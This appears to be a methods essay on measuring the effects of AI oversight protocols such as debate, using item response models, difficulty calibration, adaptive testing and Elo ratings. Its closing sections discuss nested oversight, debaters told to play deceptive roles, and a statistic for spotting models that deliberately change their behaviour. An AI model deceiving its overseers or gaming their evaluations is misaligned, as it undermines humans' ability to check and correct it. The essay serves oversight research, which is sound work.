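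The model Fu and Green tested assumes that everyone benefits equally and that the trait has the same spread in both groups. Neither was true in their second simulation, where varying effects doubled the trait's variance in the treated group. A model that measures effects in units of the trait's spread would then use the wrong unit, which probably explains at least part of the bias. The oversight model has a term for each judge's departure from the average effect, so it does not assume equal benefits. Fu and Green did not test a model with such a term, so we can't tell from their result whether it would be biased too.

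Gilbert and colleagues are more optimistic, citing simulations in which models like theirs performed well when the spread of the trait was unequal or its distribution was skewed. The disagreement may come from the size of the effects. Fu and Green simulated an average effect of two standard deviations, which is enormous by the standards of education research. Oversight protocols can also have large effects, so researchers studying them shouldn't assume that the more optimistic results apply.

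Fu and Green prefer to add up many right-or-wrong items into a score and analyse it with ordinary regression that lets effects vary between people. This is simpler than an item response model and requires fewer assumptions, but a total score can't show whether debate suits weak judges or easy items.

If five judges read the same unusually good debate, a model without a transcript term would count their verdicts as five independent pieces of evidence. The term w solves this if each item has several transcripts per protocol. If an item has only one per protocol, the predicted range applies to a new item with one new transcript, so it would be too wide for a developer who plans to hold many debates on each question.

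A single ability scale may also be too simple. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle results, reading the agent's defence raised the log-odds of a right verdict by 2.5 on correct solutions and lowered them by 1.2 on wrong ones, compared with seeing the solution alone. A single protocol effect can't describe both changes. The model would estimate a modest average gain and count the difference between correct and wrong solutions as unexplained item-by-protocol variance.

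Researchers can fix this problem by adding a term for whether the proposed solution is correct and letting the protocol's effect depend on it. The average of the two effects, about 0.6, then measures the change in the judge's ability to tell right from wrong. Half the difference between them, about 1.9, measures how much more willing the judge became to accept solutions. Signal detection theory makes the same distinction, between sensitivity and criterion, and this model also allows for differences between judges and items. To handle other failures of the single scale, such as when judges are good at logic but poor at history, researchers have to estimate a separate ability for each subject, which takes much more data.

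Items can also differ in discrimination, which the model leaves out. If a protocol simply raises ability, it will have a larger effect on items with high discrimination, and in the model this will look like a protocol that suits some items better than others. Gilbert and colleagues refitted their datasets with separate discriminations and found similar amounts of item-level variation (a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of estimates). This is reassuring for school tests and health surveys, but nobody has checked whether it holds for debates.

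### When the paired difference is enough

A randomised paired comparison, with a confidence interval computed by resampling whole items, gives a fair estimate of the average difference between protocols for the judges and mix of items tested. This holds whether or not ability lies on one scale, effects are constant or the departures follow a bell curve. It is usually the best analysis for deciding which of two protocols a particular judge model should use on a particular kind of task.

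Extra modelling often adds little. Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, compared several ways of scoring tests in randomised trials and found that giving more weight to the more informative items hardly mattered. Measurement error did matter when researchers divided an effect by the standard deviation of the scores, because noise makes that standard deviation too large and the effect too small. If the reliability is 0.54, as in the earlier example with 100 verdicts per judge, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.37. Dividing the observed effect by the square root of the reliability corrects this without an item response model, and an effect in accuracy points doesn't need the correction.

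The model's assumptions are worth making in three situations. The first is when the comparison is incomplete because judges saw different items, or some items appeared more often under one protocol, so a plain average would mix up difficulty with the effect of the protocol. The second is when researchers want to predict results for a new judge or a new kind of question. The third is when they want to know why the gain varies, for example why it differs for weak judges or easy items. In the first situation, the model can only correct for imbalances that are recorded in the data. If experimenters held debates on questions that they privately expected to go well, no term in the model would remove the bias.

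The model also needs a large enough sample, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest at least about 500 people and 20 items. Their figures come from trials in which each person receives one treatment throughout. An experiment in which every judge uses both protocols might need fewer judges but more items, since the item departures would then cause most of the uncertainty. Most published oversight experiments have enough items but only a handful of judges, so they can estimate how the effect varies between items for those judges, but not how it varies between judges.

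Researchers who fit the model should also report the paired difference. If debate gains ten points in the paired comparison and the model implies about the same gain for the same judges and items, the choice of model has not created the result. If the two differ, the most likely causes are an unbalanced design, a wrong guessing floor or a protocol that shifts judges towards accepting, and researchers can usually tell which from the verdicts for each item.

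## How can difficulty be estimated when judges are few?

Researchers can make a paired comparison without item difficulties, but they need them to report separate results for easy and hard items or to compare protocols tested on different items. If no item appears under both protocols, the difficulties have to come from outside the experiment.

Estimating an item's difficulty requires many respondents. A school exam can have thousands of candidates, while an oversight experiment may have only five judge models, or ten verdicts per item.

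### What ten verdicts reveal about an item

A verdict gives as much information about an item's difficulty as about the judge's ability, so the limits given earlier also apply to difficulty. The information per verdict is at most 0.25 if guessing is impossible and at most 0.09 on a two-choice item.

The table shows the best case, in which researchers already know the judges' abilities and the item's difficulty is ideally matched to them. The last column converts the 95% interval for difficulty into a range of accuracy, using a two-choice item that a judge gets right 81% of the time.

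| Verdicts on the item | Standard error, no guessing | Standard error, two choices | Accuracy consistent with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 54% to 98% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 59% to 96% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 73% to 88% |

After ten verdicts, the item could still be one where the judge does little better than guess or one that the judge almost always gets right. The formula also understates the uncertainty for samples this small. About 35% of the time, the first five verdicts will all be correct, and the best-fitting difficulty will be minus infinity. Another 5% of the time, two or fewer will be correct, which is below the guessing floor, so the best-fitting difficulty will be plus infinity.

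Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same model again does not create another independent respondent. A hundred verdicts from one AI judge on one item only give a more precise estimate of the item's difficulty for that judge. Suppose the difficulty varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, because one judge knows the topic and another misreads a word. With three judges, the standard error of the item's average difficulty across judges in general can't fall below 0.8/√3, or 0.46, however often each one answers.

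Rough difficulty estimates are good enough to check whether two large sets of items are equally hard on average, but not to reliably sort single items into easy and hard. If each item's estimate has an independent error of about one logit, the mean over 200 items has an error of only about 0.07 logits. Averaging does not remove an error that all the items share, and difficulties estimated from other respondents' answers may contain such an error.

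### Borrowing answers from other AI models

When an experiment's questions come from a public benchmark, researchers can estimate each question's difficulty by fitting an item response model to other AI models' existing answers, then use those estimates for their own judges.

Takayama and Shimizu did this kind of calibration for MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using results from 6,544 model entries. That number overstates the evidence, because many entries are variants of a few model families and tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions did not separate stronger models from weaker ones at all, so even answers from thousands of entries can't determine how difficult those questions are.

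Some records also include the probability that a model gave to the correct option. This distinguishes a model that gave it 55% from one that gave it 95%, though both would be scored as correct. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong results. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong results. They assumed that the probabilities were less noisy than right-or-wrong results and measured the same thing.

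Real records may not meet the second assumption. For 22 models with both kinds of record, ability estimates tended to be higher when based on right-or-wrong results than when based on probabilities. Much of the difference probably arises because a model that assigns the correct option a probability of 55% will pick it every time. If an oversight experiment collected confidence ratings under one protocol and plain verdicts under another, researchers could mistake such a difference for an effect of the protocol.

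### Predicting difficulty from the question

When a question is new and has no recorded answers, **amortized calibration** predicts its difficulty from its text, using a formula learned from questions that models have already answered. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues learned such a formula from 172 models' answers to questions in 22 datasets.

1. A language model converts each question, with a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers that represent its content.
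2. A linear formula combines these numbers into a predicted difficulty.
3. Software adjusts the formula until the Rasch model predicts the recorded answers as well as possible.

A new question needs only the first two steps. The predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question.

Truong and colleagues also tested whether calibrated difficulties make scores on different questions comparable. They scored a model on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of a benchmark. Its average score was often far from its result on the full benchmark, while the Rasch estimates captured that result. In another test, the Rasch model used a model's answers to 50 questions to predict which of 50 others that model would get right, and did much better than chance. The average score did no better than chance, but it assigns every question the same probability and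 so can't predict which ones the model will get right, which makes the comparison less impressive.

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading questions. If difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit, such a prediction leaves an error of √(1 − 0.77²), or 0.64 logits. Matching that precision would take at least 27 two-choice verdicts per item. The method has not been tested on more complex tasks, such as multi-step reasoning. In an oversight experiment, difficulty also depends on how clear the arguments in the transcript are, which can't be judged from the question's text.

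### Combining weak evidence

A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the verdicts, about which difficulties are plausible. It produces the partial pooling described earlier, and it can be centred on a difficulty predicted from text. Suppose the predicted difficulty is 1.0, with an error of 0.64, and the estimate from ten verdicts is −0.5, with a standard error of 1.05. Partial pooling then gives a combined estimate of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.55.

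Priors matter even more for discrimination. If an item happens to divide a small group perfectly into stronger models that pass and weaker ones that fail, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of priors by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Adding priors raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on one benchmark and from 38% to 76% on another.

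Using a single prior for all items can distort a comparison in which one protocol was tested on harder items. The prior pulls both sets of difficulty estimates towards the same average, so the analysis may attribute part of the difference in difficulty to the protocol. Centring the prior on difficulties predicted from each item's text reduces this problem if the predictions are sound.

### Short tests and adaptive tests

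In their main study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 language models to 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. They calibrated the questions on three quarters of the models and tested shortened versions of the benchmarks on the rest.

Three fixed tests of 25 questions, under 2% of the total, estimated three broad traits. Choosing the questions rather than drawing them at random reduced the typical error by 24% for strictness in refusing, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for the trait labelled contextual harm.

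Adaptive testing, which picks each question to suit the latest estimate of the model's ability, needed even fewer questions. After a correct answer, the next question is usually harder. On three benchmarks, estimates from about ten adaptive questions (1% to 3% of the full set) had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones, and they ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did. The advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

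These savings came after a calibration that required up to a million answers, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cautions that future models will need a new calibration. That much data collection is worthwhile for testing many similar models repeatedly, but seldom for comparing two protocols once.

Adaptive testing can also undermine the comparison between protocols, because it gives harder questions to a judge who does better with debate. Accuracy is then about the same under both protocols, and the estimated effect of debate depends on the difficulties recorded for the questions.

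Suppose the records exaggerate the differences between items, so that an item listed as one logit harder is only 0.4 logits harder for this judge. Suppose also that debate raises the judge's ability by 0.4 logits over consultancy, and that the judge can't get items right by guessing. If the judge is right half the time on items listed at 0 under consultancy and on items listed at 1 under debate, an analyst would report an effect of one logit, two and a half times the true one. If the judge had instead seen items listed at 0 under both protocols, accuracy would have risen from 50% to 60%, which matches the true effect of 0.4 logits despite the error in the records. Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating the judge's ability with practice questions, choosing one set of items suited to that ability, and testing every protocol on all of them.

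### Do borrowed difficulties fit the judges?

*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, points out that a benchmark may measure different things in two language models because their training data differ. The mismatch can be much larger between AI models and people.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a Rasch model to the answers of 21 AI models and compares the resulting difficulties with those from real candidates.

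| Exam | Correlation between AI and human difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% |
| English reading (Cambridge) | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% |

When nearly every model answers a question correctly, their answers contain almost no information about how hard it is for anyone else. Telling the models to act like weak students did not solve this, because it typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even a correlation of 0.39 between estimated and actual difficulty leaves an error 92% as large as if researchers assumed every question was equally hard.

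Results from other studies vary. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.35 for questions from a database course, where the simulated candidates came from models of different sizes and families. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports better results. Its simulated students separated mathematics questions that real students found easy from those they found hard, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 to 0.90. If half the questions are easy and the difficulty estimates are normally distributed in each group, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.46 to 0.67.

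For AI judges, researchers should estimate item difficulty from models of about the same strength. They can then check the fit with a statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to detect models that were deliberately changing their behaviour. The statistic flags respondents that fail supposedly easy items but pass supposedly hard ones. This pattern in a judge's unaided answers would suggest that the difficulties estimated from other models don't suit that judge.

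A good fit to unaided answers still doesn't establish how hard a question is with AI help. *ChatBench* tested this with 396 questions and 7,336 conversations between people and two AI models. Across questions, the correlation between the AI's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. If the two accuracies had been the same, sampling noise would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. The AI's accuracy predicted people's improvement even less well, with a correlation of 0.26 to 0.27. Combining the AI's accuracy with that of people working alone raised the correlation with assisted accuracy to only 0.55 to 0.63.

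The gap between the two AI models also shrank, from 25 points when they worked alone to nine or five points when they worked with people, depending on whether the people first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out information that the AI needed, and sometimes caught its mistakes. Missing information is mostly not a problem in a debate on a fixed question, because the experimenters give the debaters the full text. But the judge must still follow the arguments, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of whether solo difficulty predicts difficulty under debate.

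### When an item favours one group

An item shows **differential item functioning** if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. A gap in raw scores alone does not show this, because one group may have higher ability.

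Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared students with six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. For each item, they modelled the log-odds of a correct answer as

β₀ + β₁ × R + β₂ × G + β₃ × R × G,

where R is the respondent's score on all the other items, and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If β₂ differs from zero while β₃ is zero, the item favours one group equally at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability.

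This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 exam items. On a chemistry question about the conservation of matter, 98% of chatbot answers were correct, compared with 48% of students' answers. On another that depended on the phrase "under the same conditions", 37% of chatbot answers and 78% of students' answers were correct. Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did relatively well where formal rules applied, and relatively badly with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

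Zeinfeld and colleagues also replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times, to see how often the method flagged items when there was no real difference. It flagged none on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, most false alarms came from three items that hardly separated strong students from weak ones. However, the chatbot group consisted of 20 runs from each of six models rather than separate individuals like the students. Runs of the same model tend to share mistakes, so the true rate of false alarms for chatbots may be higher than this check suggests.

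Before borrowing difficulties from the calibrating models, researchers could use the method to compare those models with their own judges on unaided questions, then drop items that favour either group. With only a handful of judges, they would detect only large differences. They could also treat the two protocols as the groups. The method would then flag items on which debate helps judges much more or much less than usual. This difference is the item's departure in the previous section's model.

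### Elo ratings for judges and debaters

Researchers often rate debaters with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If a player has rating E₁ and the opponent has rating E₂, the player's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The Elo model is the Rasch model on a different scale, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or 2.3 logits, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

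*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used Elo ratings to put overseers and the systems they oversee on a common scale. Many pairings of AI models played four games, including debate. Each model got one rating as overseer, which in debate is the judge, and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. These ratings were then compared with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. In debates on questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat.

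The Elo ratings describe performance on the questions tested, because the formula has no term for an item's difficulty. Researchers could add one, making the log-odds of a correct verdict equal to the judge's ability minus the debaters' strength minus the item's difficulty. They would also need a guessing floor, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, and the basic formula would rate that judge as equal to every debater.

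Engels and colleagues also predicted how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they predicted a 51.7% chance that every step would succeed in debate, and a 9% to 14% chance in the other games.

These predictions extend straight lines fitted to the tested models. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to level off at both ends, because very weak players can't play it and very strong ones have nothing left to learn, but their predictions assume it doesn't. The researchers also instructed models to play deceptive roles, and models that have learned to deceive might follow a different line.

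Suppose the strongest tested judge has a debate rating of 1,150, and debaters of every tested strength have a rating of 1,000. The judge is right 70% of the time. If the judge's rating keeps rising by half a point for each point of general ability, judges 400 points stronger will be right 88% of the time. If the judge's rating has levelled off, they will still be right 70% of the time. If it has levelled off and debaters' ratings start rising by half a point for each point of general ability, judges will be right only 43% of the time against debaters 400 points stronger. All three possibilities fit the same tested results, and only tests with stronger models can distinguish them.
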